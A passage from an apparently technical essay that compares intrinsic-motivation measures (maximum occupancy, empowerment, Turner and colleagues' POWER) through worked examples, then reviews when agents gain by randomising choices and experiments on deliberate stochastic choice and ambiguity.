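$$V_\pi(s) = E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t) + \beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

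The weight $\alpha$ sets the reward for randomness in the agent's choices, and $\beta$ sets the reward for randomness in the environment. The use of entropy follows from three requirements: visiting a rarer path must count for more, the measure must be smooth, and the total for a path must be the sum of the amounts for its steps.

Over a single step, the quiet room scores $\alpha$ and the noisy room scores $\alpha + 3\beta$. The scores are equal if $\beta$ is zero, and the noisy room's is higher if $\beta$ is positive. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, the quiet room scores 1 and the noisy room scores −2. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative $\beta$ approximates empowerment, but they don't pursue that case. The score also depends on the number of buttons, even if they all do the same thing. Adding two buttons to the noisy room would raise its score to $2\alpha + 3\beta$, which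 is higher than the quiet room's score even when $\beta$ is zero.

With $\beta = 0$, the optimal policy comes from the soft backup described earlier, with no rewards and no prior over actions. A uniform prior would cancel the benefit of having more actions, and the agent would move at random.

The principle produces something like a survival instinct, because a dead agent has only one action, "stay", and therefore has no entropy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, a safe state that offers two harmless actions forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 bits, while death has a value of 0. At a fork where one action leads to safety and the other to death, the agent chooses death with probability $1/(1+2^{9})$, or about once in 500 visits.

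Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran simulations with $\beta = 0$ unless they were studying its effect:

- In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, the agent explored everywhere unless food provided little energy, and it headed straight for food when its energy was low. A comparison agent that wanted food and survival stayed near one food source, although 45 per cent of its moves were random. A random walker starved.
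- In a game of cat and mouse, the mouse lured the cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise 90 per cent of the time.
- With the cart and pole, the agent swung the pole from side to side. An agent maximising empowerment kept it near upright, as the causal entropic force had done.
- An agent with a pet could open or close a fence. It left the fence open about half the time at $\beta = 0$ and almost always at $\beta = 1$, when the pet's random movements counted towards its own score.

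Another experiment made movement in one of the four rooms random, whatever the agent did. A larger $\beta$ drew the agent into this noisy room, while a discount factor closer to 1 kept it away because the agent couldn't reliably get to food from there. An agent that likes noise for its own sake may still avoid it if the noise could limit its later choices.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that the simulated agents' survival instinct depends on how the model represents death. Physically, a dying body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent that values entropy ought to be drawn to death. The simulated agents avoid it because the modeller has already separated the agent's actions from the rest of the world and given dead agents only one action. This objection doesn't invalidate the simulations, but it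 weakens the claim that survival follows from entropy alone, since the agents' behaviour depends largely on that separation.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, draws a reward function $R$ at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, finds the optimal value of the state for that reward function, and averages over all the draws:

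$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a per-step average, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In the noisy room the agent gets the average of eight such rewards, whatever it does, so POWER is 1/2. In the quiet room it gets the higher of two, which averages

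$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

This is the earlier comparison between a maximum and a mean, averaged over goals. It is close to Kreps's formula for the value of a menu, but with reward functions drawn from the modeller's distribution instead of the diner's possible tastes.

Turner and colleagues use small worked examples instead of simulations. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay, or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, has 2/3. If the agent can't stay in the neighbouring state and has to come straight back, the figure is

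$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\Bigl(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\Bigr),$$

or about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent still has two states within reach, but it can enjoy the neighbouring one only half the time.

POWER depends on the distribution over goals as well as the layout of the states. Turner and colleagues note that a dead end has the highest possible POWER if all the probability is on the goal of being there. In the two rooms, doubling the range of rewards for the eight noisy states would raise the noisy room's POWER to 1 and leave the quiet room's at 2/3. Turner and colleagues therefore ask which state has more POWER for most ways of assigning the same rewards to states, which leads to theorems about what most reward functions favour.

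### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Two more rooms help to separate the measures. In the slippery room, each button leads to the wrong one of two states 10 per cent of the time. In the sorted room, the left button leads at random to one of four states and the right button to one of four others. The table gives scores for a single step, with both buttons pressed equally often and $\alpha = 1$:

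| Room | Path entropy | Empowerment | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = 1 | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Slippery | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.63 |
| Sorted | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Noisy | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |

Empowerment is higher in the sorted room, while POWER is higher in the slippery room. An agent that wants one particular state can get it 90 per cent of the time in the slippery room, but at most 25 per cent of the time in the sorted room. But the sorted room is better for signalling yes or no with the buttons, because the receiver can always tell which button the sender pressed. Empowerment measures how well an agent could send messages through its environment, which is related to how well it can get what it wants but isn't the same.

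Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives intuitive answers in some situations where empowerment doesn't. For example, empowerment depends on where the agent can end up, but not on what it can do on the way. Suppose a traveller picks one of two towns for lunch and then one of two towns for the night. In the first region, each lunch town has a road to only one overnight town, a different one for each. In the second, both lunch towns have roads to both overnight towns. Empowerment at the start is 1 bit in both regions, whether we look one step ahead or two. But only the second region lets the traveller choose the best lunch town and the best overnight town independently. If each town's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, with no discounting, the best trip has an average total reward of 1.33 in the second region and 1.23 in the first.

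Another difficulty is that empowerment requires a fixed number of steps, and its value may not converge as that number grows. Suppose a hall has four rooms around it, and the agent must return to the hall after each visit. Starting from the hall, empowerment is 2 bits for any odd number of steps and 0 for any even number. POWER does converge in this example. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, it approaches 0.65, the average of the expected rewards of the best room (0.8) and the hall (0.5).

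### How far ahead to look

All four measures depend on a horizon or a discount factor. Suppose one door opens onto four dead ends, and another opens onto two passages that each split in two at every later step. The first door leads to more places after one step (four against two), but the second leads to more after three steps (eight against four). Tsiokos found a similar effect in a simulated ring-shaped world. Empowerment over one step was 1.05 bits in both versions of the world. Over two steps, it was 1.66 bits in the version where the effect of a move depended on its timing, and 1.12 bits in the other.

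Looking further ahead can require much more computation. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put agents in a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. An agent could find out whether a source had food only by going there, so its state included its beliefs about the food. The sources were eight moves apart, but the empowerment agent looked only five moves ahead, and it stayed near one source. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five moves and nearly 10 million sequences of ten. The maximum occupancy agent didn't have this problem because its value obeys a Bellman equation. It moved back and forth between the sources.

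Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tested active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and try to reduce uncertainty. Those agents mostly settled near one source too. When their randomness was set to match the occupancy agent's, they survived about as long but travelled between the sources only 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. This shows that equally random choices can lead to very different amounts of exploration. However, the comparison covers only one small environment, and Moreno-Bote helped to develop the maximum occupancy principle. It also isn't a fair test of empowerment in general, since a longer horizon might have changed the empowerment agent's behaviour.

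### What counts as a different outcome

Each measure also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. If we split each of the quiet room's two states by which of 16 random patterns the dust on the floor has formed, path entropy rises from 1 bit to 5. Empowerment stays at 1 bit, because the agent doesn't control the dust. But if the agent could also choose between a red and a blue version of one of the states, empowerment would rise to 1.58 bits and POWER to 3/4, even if nobody cared about the colour. POWER rises because its distribution gives each version an independent reward. A modeller who knew that colour didn't matter could give both versions the same reward, and POWER would stay at 2/3.

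Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, ran into this problem with a maze for a simulated mouse. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, with an electric shock on the other side. The mouse can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it can't leave. They calculated empowerment one step ahead at three points:

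- At the start it is 1 bit. Left and right both give an even chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as one action, and the cue counts as another.
- After going left or right it is 0, because every action then has the same result.
- After visiting the cue it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, since all three actions now have different, predictable results.

The cue gives the mouse control by giving it information, much like the hint about the envelopes. But this result depends on leaving the mouse's position out of what it observes. In a standard software version of the maze, the mouse also observes where it is, so going left and going right lead to different observations from the start. Empowerment is then already at its maximum, so visiting the cue can't raise it. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. This solves the problem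 in the maze, but it requires the modeller to know something about the agent's goals, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

### When a count is a poor guide to value

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an AI system can get better at maximising utility by keeping more future actions open. This is reasonable when the agent doesn't yet know its goal and can reliably reach each outcome. Even then, the value of an extra option depends on the possible goals. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ options is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, so going from 10 options to 20 adds only about 0.04. If exactly one of 100 states is worth 1 and the rest 0, $n$ options are worth $n/100$ on average, and the same increase adds 0.10. Doubling the number of options raises empowerment by 1 bit in both cases.

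Once the agent knows its goal, empowerment can rank a worse state above a better one, just as the length of a menu can. A corridor that leads only to prize a has zero empowerment, while a hall with eight doors, each leading to a different prize worse than a, has 3 bits.

Wilson and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, which assumes that the agent might do anything, from actual empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. Their mouse would also score badly on actual empowerment, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese. There is only one thing it would do at each step, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout, even though it gets the cheese every time.

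## When an agent gains by randomising its own choice

The agents in the maximum occupancy simulations act at random because their score rewards variety. An agent that maximises only expected discounted reward gains nothing by randomising in a finite MDP, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) traces this result to Richard Bellman's 1957 work.

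Randomising can help if the problem differs from an ordinary MDP, for instance because the agent has a budget, forgets where it is, or faces an opponent who can predict it. In some of these cases, a lottery in the environment would work as well as the agent randomising its own choice, and in others it would work worse or better.

### Why an ordinary MDP doesn't need a coin

Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability $q$ and action $b$ otherwise, and then carries on as before. The value of doing so is

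$$q\,Q(s,a) + (1-q)\,Q(s,b).$$

This is linear in $q$, so no mixture beats the better of the two endpoints, as with the mixtures of the three prizes earlier.

The same reasoning covers a policy that randomises in many states. Under any policy $\pi$, the value of a state is an average over actions:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

In each state, $V^\pi$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the actions $\pi$ might choose, so at least one action has a $Q^\pi$ as high as $V^\pi$. Always taking such an action gives a deterministic policy that has at least as high a value as $\pi$ from every starting state. Taking the action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation gives a policy that no other policy beats.

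The result extends beyond small problems. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a version for more general sets of states: if an optimal policy exists, some deterministic policy is also optimal. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) proves that randomising brings no gain even when actions take effect several steps later, though the best policy may then have to change over time.

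The proof assumes that the agent may choose either end of the line, that it can tell $s$ apart from other states, that the environment's probabilities don't depend on $q$, and that only expected value matters.

### A limit on expected cost

Suppose action A earns 10 at a cost of 4, action B earns 2 at no cost, and the expected cost must not exceed 2. Always taking A breaks the limit, and always taking B earns only 2. An agent that takes A with probability $p$ earns $2 + 8p$ on average, at an expected cost of $4p$. This average is still linear in $p$, but the cost limit caps $p$ at 1/2, where the agent earns 6.

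Another way to see this is to subtract 2 from the reward for each unit of cost. A is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, the same as B, so the agent has no preference between the two actions and can mix them in whatever proportion uses up the budget exactly.

Even with constraints, an agent needs little randomness. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) studies trials that assign treatments based on earlier patients' results. It uses work by Eitan Altman to show that some optimal policy has no more randomised actions than there are constraints. In problems that eventually end, the agent can do all its randomising at the start. According to *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012), an agent with $W$ constraints can pick at random among $W+1$ deterministic policies, each differing from the next in exactly one state. In the example, that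 means tossing one coin to choose between A and B.

The coin is a solution only if the designer wants to limit the average cost. Half the time the agent incurs a cost of 4, twice the limit. That may be acceptable for a firm that has to keep down the average emissions of a thousand vans, but not for a hospital that has to limit each patient's dose of radiation. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that if the limit must hold after every possible history, a deterministic policy is optimal again. A mixture is then acceptable only if every policy in it is acceptable, so the agent can use the best of them. In the example this is B, worth 2.

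*Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) proves that deterministic policies also remain optimal when an agent can use only the resources it holds, such as a truck or a forklift. Randomising doesn't reduce the equipment the agent needs, because an agent that uses a truck on only half of all days still needs a whole truck.

A lottery supplied by the environment can replace the agent's coin here if it has the right odds. A machine that performs A or B with equal probability also earns 6 at an expected cost of 2, whereas one that performs A three quarters of the time exceeds the limit. The agent can also use the environment's randomness to make its own choice. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove that under certain technical conditions a deterministic policy is optimal, despite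 the constraints, if the starting state and all transitions are "atomless", meaning that no single state has a positive probability. A temperature measured to unlimited decimal places could be such a state. An agent could then take A whenever the ninth decimal is even, a policy that is formally deterministic but works because the agent uses the reading as a coin.

If the agent faces the same choice many times and the limit applies to the average over all rounds, it can alternate between A and B instead of randomising, and earn an average of 6 a round.

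### Forgetting where you are

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the problem of the absent-minded driver in 1997. A driver's route home has two intersections. Turning off at the first leads to a bad neighbourhood, worth 0, turning off at the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver can't tell the intersections apart and, on reaching one, can't remember whether there was another before it.

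A deterministic driver has only two rules to choose from. "Always turn off" is worth 0 and "always continue" is worth 1. If the driver instead continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, the trip is worth

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The trip's expected value is a quadratic function of $p$ because the driver uses the same $p$ twice. It peaks at 4/3 when $p = 2/3$.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in what happens when the driver reconsiders this plan at an intersection. A driver following the plan reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of the intersections the driver reaches are first ones. If the driver now reconsiders, assuming that any new probability would apply at both intersections, the best probability of continuing is 1/3 instead of 2/3, although nothing unexpected has happened.

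Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver can change only the present choice, not the one at the other intersection. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection, given the plan for the second, and 1 at the second, for an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Turning off is also worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver is indifferent and has no reason to abandon the plan. Their reply seems right for someone who makes one choice at a time. Both sides agree that 2/3 is the best plan before setting off.

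Whether an outside lottery would do as well depends on how its draws at the two intersections are related:

- A single coin toss before the trip doesn't help. It can only select between the two deterministic rules, so the trip is worth at most 1.
- A separate traffic light at each intersection, green with probability 2/3, is exactly as good as the driver's own randomising.
- Two lights that always show opposite colours are better. If the first is equally likely to be green or red, a driver who continues on green gets home half the time, so the trip is worth 2.

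The opposite lights do better because they never send the driver through both intersections. The driver's own device can't achieve this without a record of its earlier result.

A forgetful agent needs to randomise only where it is unsure which state it is in. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that an agent without memory can act deterministically on any observation that only one state could have produced. If the second intersection had a signpost, the driver could continue where there was no signpost, turn off where there was one, and get 4 every time.

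### An opponent who predicts the agent

In the game of matching pennies, an agent and an opponent each show heads or tails. The agent loses 1 if the coins match and wins 1 if they don't. An opponent who knows the agent's policy beats any deterministic one. If the agent shows heads with probability $p$, it gets $1-2p$ on average when the opponent shows heads and $2p-1$ when the opponent shows tails, so it can count on

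$$\min(1-2p,\; 2p-1).$$

Each expression is a straight line in $p$, and the lower of the two lines is highest where they cross, at $p = 1/2$. Choosing this value guarantees an average of 0 instead of −1. Game theorists call such a policy a mixed strategy.

The best odds needn't be even. Suppose a guard can protect one of two stores, which hold goods worth 3 and 1, and a thief who knows the guard's policy robs whichever store has the higher expected payoff. If the guard always protects the more valuable store, the thief takes 1 a night from the other. If the guard instead protects the more valuable store with probability 3/4 each night, the expected loss falls to 0.75, because the thief can expect 3 × 1/4 from that store and 1 × 3/4 from the other.

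The gain from randomising depends on the opponent's ability to adapt. An opponent who shows heads 60 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does, is equivalent to a chance node. The agent should then always show tails, which earns 0.2 a round, and the deterministic-policy theorem applies again.

A coin tossed by the environment is as good as the agent's own, as long as the opponent can't see or predict the result. A coin that both players see before choosing is useless to the agent, and so is a private random number generator whose output the opponent can predict.

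### The problem an entropy-seeking policy solves

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, the source of the soft backup described earlier, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. An ordinary MDP never requires randomness, but in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) find two problems for which the resulting random policy is optimal. These resemble the absent-minded driver and the predicting opponent.

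One is a search for a hidden goal. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. The agent opens one jar per attempt, follows the same policy every time, and doesn't remember earlier attempts. An agent that always opens the left jar will never find a cookie in the right one. If the policy opens the correct jar with probability $\pi$, finding the cookie takes $1/\pi$ attempts on average, so the agent should minimise

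$$\frac{0.8}{\pi(\text{left})} + \frac{0.2}{\pi(\text{right})}.$$

Eysenbach and Levine show that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs. In this example they are 2/3 and 1/3, and the search takes 1.8 attempts on average. It would take 2 if the agent chose by tossing a fair coin, or if it opened each jar with a probability equal to its belief that the cookie is there.

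An entropy-seeking agent arrives at these odds if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. The proof shows that a suitable reward exists, but it doesn't show that the rewards designers normally use are suitable. An agent with a memory would do better without randomness, by opening the left jar first and then the right if needed, which takes 1.2 attempts on average.

The forgetful agent would do just as well if a machine opened jars for it at random, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, as it does with its own policy. But if the cookie were hidden again at random before each attempt, the agent should always open the left jar, and would need 1.25 attempts on average.

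In the other problem, an adversary chooses part of the reward. For a single choice, the connection follows from an identity:

$$E_\pi[r(a)] + H(\pi) = \min_{q}\; E_\pi\bigl[r(a) - \log q(a)\bigr],$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. We can read $q$ as an adversary's forecast of what the agent will do. The agent earns more for an action the adversary thought unlikely, and the adversary's best forecast is the agent's true policy. The entropy bonus is therefore what an agent can count on when its opponent knows its odds and its reward depends on being hard to predict.

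This justifies entropy-seeking in some problems, but it doesn't make randomness valuable in general. Eysenbach and Levine point out that researchers who train random policies often test the deterministic version instead, which suggests that randomness was useful for learning and not part of the goal. They also cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always used "probability matching", choosing each option about as often as it was rewarded, while rats almost always chose the better option. If one option is rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, matching wins 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, while always choosing the better option wins 80 per cent of the time.

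### Raiffa's coin

Most people in Ellsberg's problem avoid betting on the box with an unknown mix of black and white balls. In 1961 Howard Raiffa objected that they could remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin. Someone who bets on black if the coin lands heads and on white if it lands tails wins with probability one half, whichever ball is drawn.

Suppose the agent thinks the chance of black is between 0.3 and 0.7, and judges each option by its worst case. Betting on black is then worth 0.3, as is betting on white, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth 0.5. As in matching pennies, the worst-case value is the lower of two lines, and mixing the bets equally reaches the point where they cross.

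Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, argues that this depends on when the agent thinks the coin resolves. If the ball comes first, the coin gives even odds for each colour. If the coin comes first, the agent ends up holding an ambiguous bet whichever way it lands. Both bets are worth 0.3, so the coin is worth 0.3 too. Saito thinks that either view is legitimate and represents the agent's own view by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The value of a set of bets $A$ is

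$$U(A) = \max_{\rho}\Bigl[\delta\,u\Bigl(\sum_{f\in A}\rho(f) f\Bigr) + (1-\delta)\sum_{f\in A}\rho(f)\,u(f)\Bigr],$$

where $\rho$ gives the probabilities with which the agent picks each bet, and $u$ is the worst-case value. In the example, the best $\rho$ is the even coin, and the freedom to bet on either colour is worth $0.3 + 0.2\delta$. An agent with $\delta = 1$ treats the unknown box just like the known one, even though it dislikes ambiguity.

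Saito also raises two practical problems. Ellsberg's questions fix the colour in advance, so there is nothing to randomise between. The agent must also stick to the result, but once the toss comes out as black, it holds a bet worth 0.3 and would like to toss again. A lottery supplied and carried out by someone else can therefore be better than the agent's own coin.

Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, develop a theory in which the coin is always tossed before the uncertainty resolves, so the mixed bet is exactly as ambiguous as the bets it combines. They note that the order is not apparent in many real problems. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and model an agent who avoids tossing a coin beforehand because it brings more ambiguous events into play without providing a hedge.

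### Do people use the hedge?

In *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (2022), Baillon, Halevy and Li tested the role of timing with more than 400 people. Participants could win 10 euros by betting on a bag with one red and one blue chip, or 10.20 euros by betting on a bag of unknown composition. In one group, each person chose a colour and then chose once between the bags. About half of this group gave up the extra 20 cents to avoid ambiguity.

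In the other groups, people chose a bag for each colour, and a die decided which choice counted. The die served the same purpose as Raiffa's coin, since anyone who picked the ambiguous bag for both colours had an even chance of winning, whatever the bag contained. Only 25 to 29 per cent of people in these groups consistently avoided the ambiguous bag. It made little difference whether the die was rolled before the choices or after the draw, which is evidence against the idea that people reason through the events in order.

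A follow-up experiment tested whether people toss a coin in their heads. For some participants in the single-choice group, the experimenters filled the unknown bag only after the choice, which should make mental randomising useless in Saito's model. Behaviour didn't change, so participants probably hadn't been randomising. They seem to have hedged only when the experiment gave them a way to do it.

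Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, offered the coin openly. The known box gave a 49 per cent chance of winning. Some participants could choose a coin toss between the two colours in the unknown box, which the experimenters carried out after drawing the balls. This gave a 50 per cent chance. Others were free to imagine a coin but had to name a colour themselves. One video explained Raiffa's argument, and another described the same coin from the point of view of someone who has already seen it land. The table shows how many people still bet on the known box:

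| | No coin on offer | Coin on offer |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% |
| Raiffa's argument only | 27% | 29% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% |

After both videos, people offered a real coin were much less likely to pick the known box than people who had to imagine one. This fits the view that the hedge works for many people only when someone else commits to the result. But each group had only 44 to 60 people, and Kuzmics and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data. The 23 per cent who turned down the real coin accepted a lower chance of winning, which no standard theory of ambiguity aversion can justify.

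### Preferences that aren't linear in probability

An agent that doesn't rank lotteries by expected utility can want to randomise even when it knows all the odds. Mark Machina suggested in 1985 that this might explain why people choose differently when they face the same options again.

Suppose an investor scores a gamble by its mean minus its average shortfall below the mean. One gamble pays 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 8 and its average shortfall is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so it scores 6.4. Another pays 5 with probability 0.8 and 40 otherwise. Its mean is 12 and its average shortfall is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so it also scores 6.4. Choosing between them by tossing a fair coin gives a mean of 10 and an average shortfall of 3, for a score of 7. The coin toss helps because the investor then measures every shortfall from the combined mean of 10, instead of from 8 or 12.

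Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, show when a random decision can beat every deterministic one. This can happen under several common risk measures that penalise deviations from the mean. But if the measure is convex (it rewards diversification) and the agent can divide its stake freely, no random decision beats the best deterministic one. An investor who puts half the money into each gamble, with independent results, scores 7.2 and gains nothing by tossing the coin. Delage and colleagues also show that when the probabilities are ambiguous, for any ambiguity-averse measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition, there is some problem in which randomising is strictly better.

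Whether an agent gains by randomising can also depend on whether it seeks or avoids risk. Suppose it can choose between a sure 6 and a 30 per cent chance of 10, with 0 otherwise. An agent that scores options by the average of the best half of outcomes gives both a 6, but gives a coin toss between them 7.2, so it gains by randomising. An agent that averages the worst half scores them at 6 and 0, and the coin toss at 1.8, so it takes the sure 6. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies the risk-seeking version in processes that run indefinitely, and proves that the agent needs to randomise in at most one state.

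People may also mix because they are unsure how to value things. In the model in *Deliberately Stochastic*, a cautious agent has several utility functions and judges a lottery by whichever gives the lowest value. If one lottery scores 8 on one scale and 2 on another, and a second lottery scores 2 and 8, each is worth 2, but an even mixture scores 5 on both. (The actual model converts the scores into sums of money before comparing them.)

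All these agents care only about the final odds, so a machine that offers the right mixture of lotteries is as good for them as tossing their own coin. The machine may be better for the cautious agent, because that agent would want to toss its own coin again as soon as the coin had selected one of the lotteries.

### Experiments on deliberate randomisation

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 people to choose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. Only one randomly selected decision determined payment, so a person who chose one lottery twice and the other once in three repetitions was in effect choosing a 2:1 mixture of the two.

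When questions were repeated far apart and without warning, 90 per cent of participants varied their answers at least once, possibly because their moods changed or they made mistakes. But 71 per cent also varied their answers when they knew the same question would come three times in a row. In a separate task, 29 per cent paid a small fee at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them. Almost all of this happened on "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. With stakes ten times as high, half of the participants still varied their answers to a question repeated in a row.

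Later experiments offered mixtures in other ways. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), reports that 53 per cent of people in one study accepted a free coin toss, and that 95 per cent in another chose a mixture at least once when they could set the odds. In a German university admissions system that picked one of several rankings at random, 14 per cent of applicants submitted contradictory rankings with no strategic reason.

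Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the original design while tracking participants' mouse movements. Of the participants, 84 per cent varied their answers across distant repetitions and 65 per cent across consecutive ones. In consecutive repetitions, the mouse wandered on the first answer and then took a much straighter path, as if the person had made a plan and was carrying it out. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, used different lotteries with 109 students. When the repetitions became consecutive, the rate of varied answers fell from 38.4 to 27.1 per cent on hard questions and from 34.3 to 20.4 per cent on easy ones. Randomising was therefore much less confined to hard questions than in the original experiment.

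In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) favour the older explanation of inconsistent choices, that people make more errors when two options are almost equally good, over the idea that such choices are usually deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that differences in expected utility explained little of the variation, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the options in the original questions were either very close or very unequal, so the labels "hard" and "easy" already captured the effect of utility differences. In new experiments with intermediate questions, utility differences predicted inconsistency well.

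They also asked the same people to choose repeatedly and to state whether they wanted a mixture, and found that the proportions didn't match. When a coin toss cost money, participants took it only 4.5 per cent of the time, and 165 out of 221 never did. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (2024), Shi, Qiu and colleagues instead made the random choice free and charged a small fee for picking a specific option, and most participants let the computer choose at least some of the time.

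Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran a more direct test with 900 people. Participants first mixed two lotteries in any proportions they liked. They then chose between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had just made, and could mix again. Someone with a strict preference for the first mixture should now take all of it, while someone whose mixture expressed only a noisy preference for one lottery should lean towards that lottery again. Among participants who had mixed at all, fewer than 15 per cent of answers fitted a strict preference for the mixture, which is less than random answers would have produced. Between 75 and 80 per cent fitted a noisy preference for one of the lotteries.

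Adeney's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that most mixing is a deliberate hedge, although a minority may want to hedge. Whether mixing is deliberate matters to anyone who chooses on other people's behalf. A lottery with the same odds suits a person who wants the mixture, but a person whose choices are noisy would usually be better off with the option they pick most often.

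## Whether agents with unknown goals favour options over lotteries

A menu is worth at least as much as a lottery over the same prizes, so we can predict which one an agent will take without knowing what it wants. We can't do this when the prizes differ, because some travellers would prefer a draw between Rome and Lisbon to a choice between Oslo and Bergen, and others wouldn't. But we can still ask which offer a traveller with unknown tastes is more likely to accept.

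### Drawing the utilities at random

Suppose the utility of each prize is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent knows these utilities, but we don't. It must choose between a menu of two prizes, from which it can later pick one, and a third prize for certain. Each of the three prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the menu with probability 2/3.

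Now replace the third prize with an even lottery over two other prizes. The lottery's utility $M$ is the average of two random numbers. If $M$ has the value $m$, both prizes on the menu are worse than the lottery with probability $m^2$. The menu is therefore better with probability

$$1 - E[M^2] = 1 - \Bigl(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{24}\Bigr) = \tfrac{17}{24} \approx 0.71,$$

where 1/4 is the square of $M$'s mean and 1/24 is its variance.

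The menu has this advantage because it offers a choice. A single sure prize is better than the lottery exactly half the time, because both have utilities spread symmetrically around 1/2.

A lottery does worse against several sure prizes at once than against one. If the agent can pick either of two sure prizes or the lottery, the lottery is best only 7/24 of the time (29 per cent), and each sure prize is best 17/48 of the time (35 per cent). The lottery is the least likely of the three to be best, even though it is as likely to be better than each sure prize as to be worse. This is because the best of three options usually has an especially high value, and the average of two prizes is rarely extreme. The lottery is also the worst of the three only 7/24 of the time.

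Spreading the lottery over more prizes makes this effect stronger. An even lottery over $n$ prizes is better than both sure prizes with probability $1/4 + 1/(12n)$, which is about 26 per cent for ten prizes and never falls below 25 per cent.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow asks the same kind of question about Sia, the artificial agent from "Pay for Ignorance", but supposes that its desires are sampled at random from all the desires it could have. The answer depends on how much is included in the description of an outcome. In a small-world decision, two different acts could lead to the same outcome, whereas in a grand-world decision every outcome includes the act that led to it, so Sia can care about what it does as well as what it gets.

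In the earlier case, which Gallow calls "Certain and Uncertain Acts", an uncertain act could never be better than every certain one. That case is a small-world decision, but in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make any given act uniquely best, since Sia might like performing it.

With three prizes, a, b and c, and uniform utilities, each sure prize is better than an even lottery over the three half the time, but the lottery is never better than all three sure prizes. If we treat getting a prize by choice and getting it by luck as separate outcomes with independent utilities, the lottery is the best of the four options 1/6 of the time, and each sure prize is best 5/18 of the time, or about 28 per cent.

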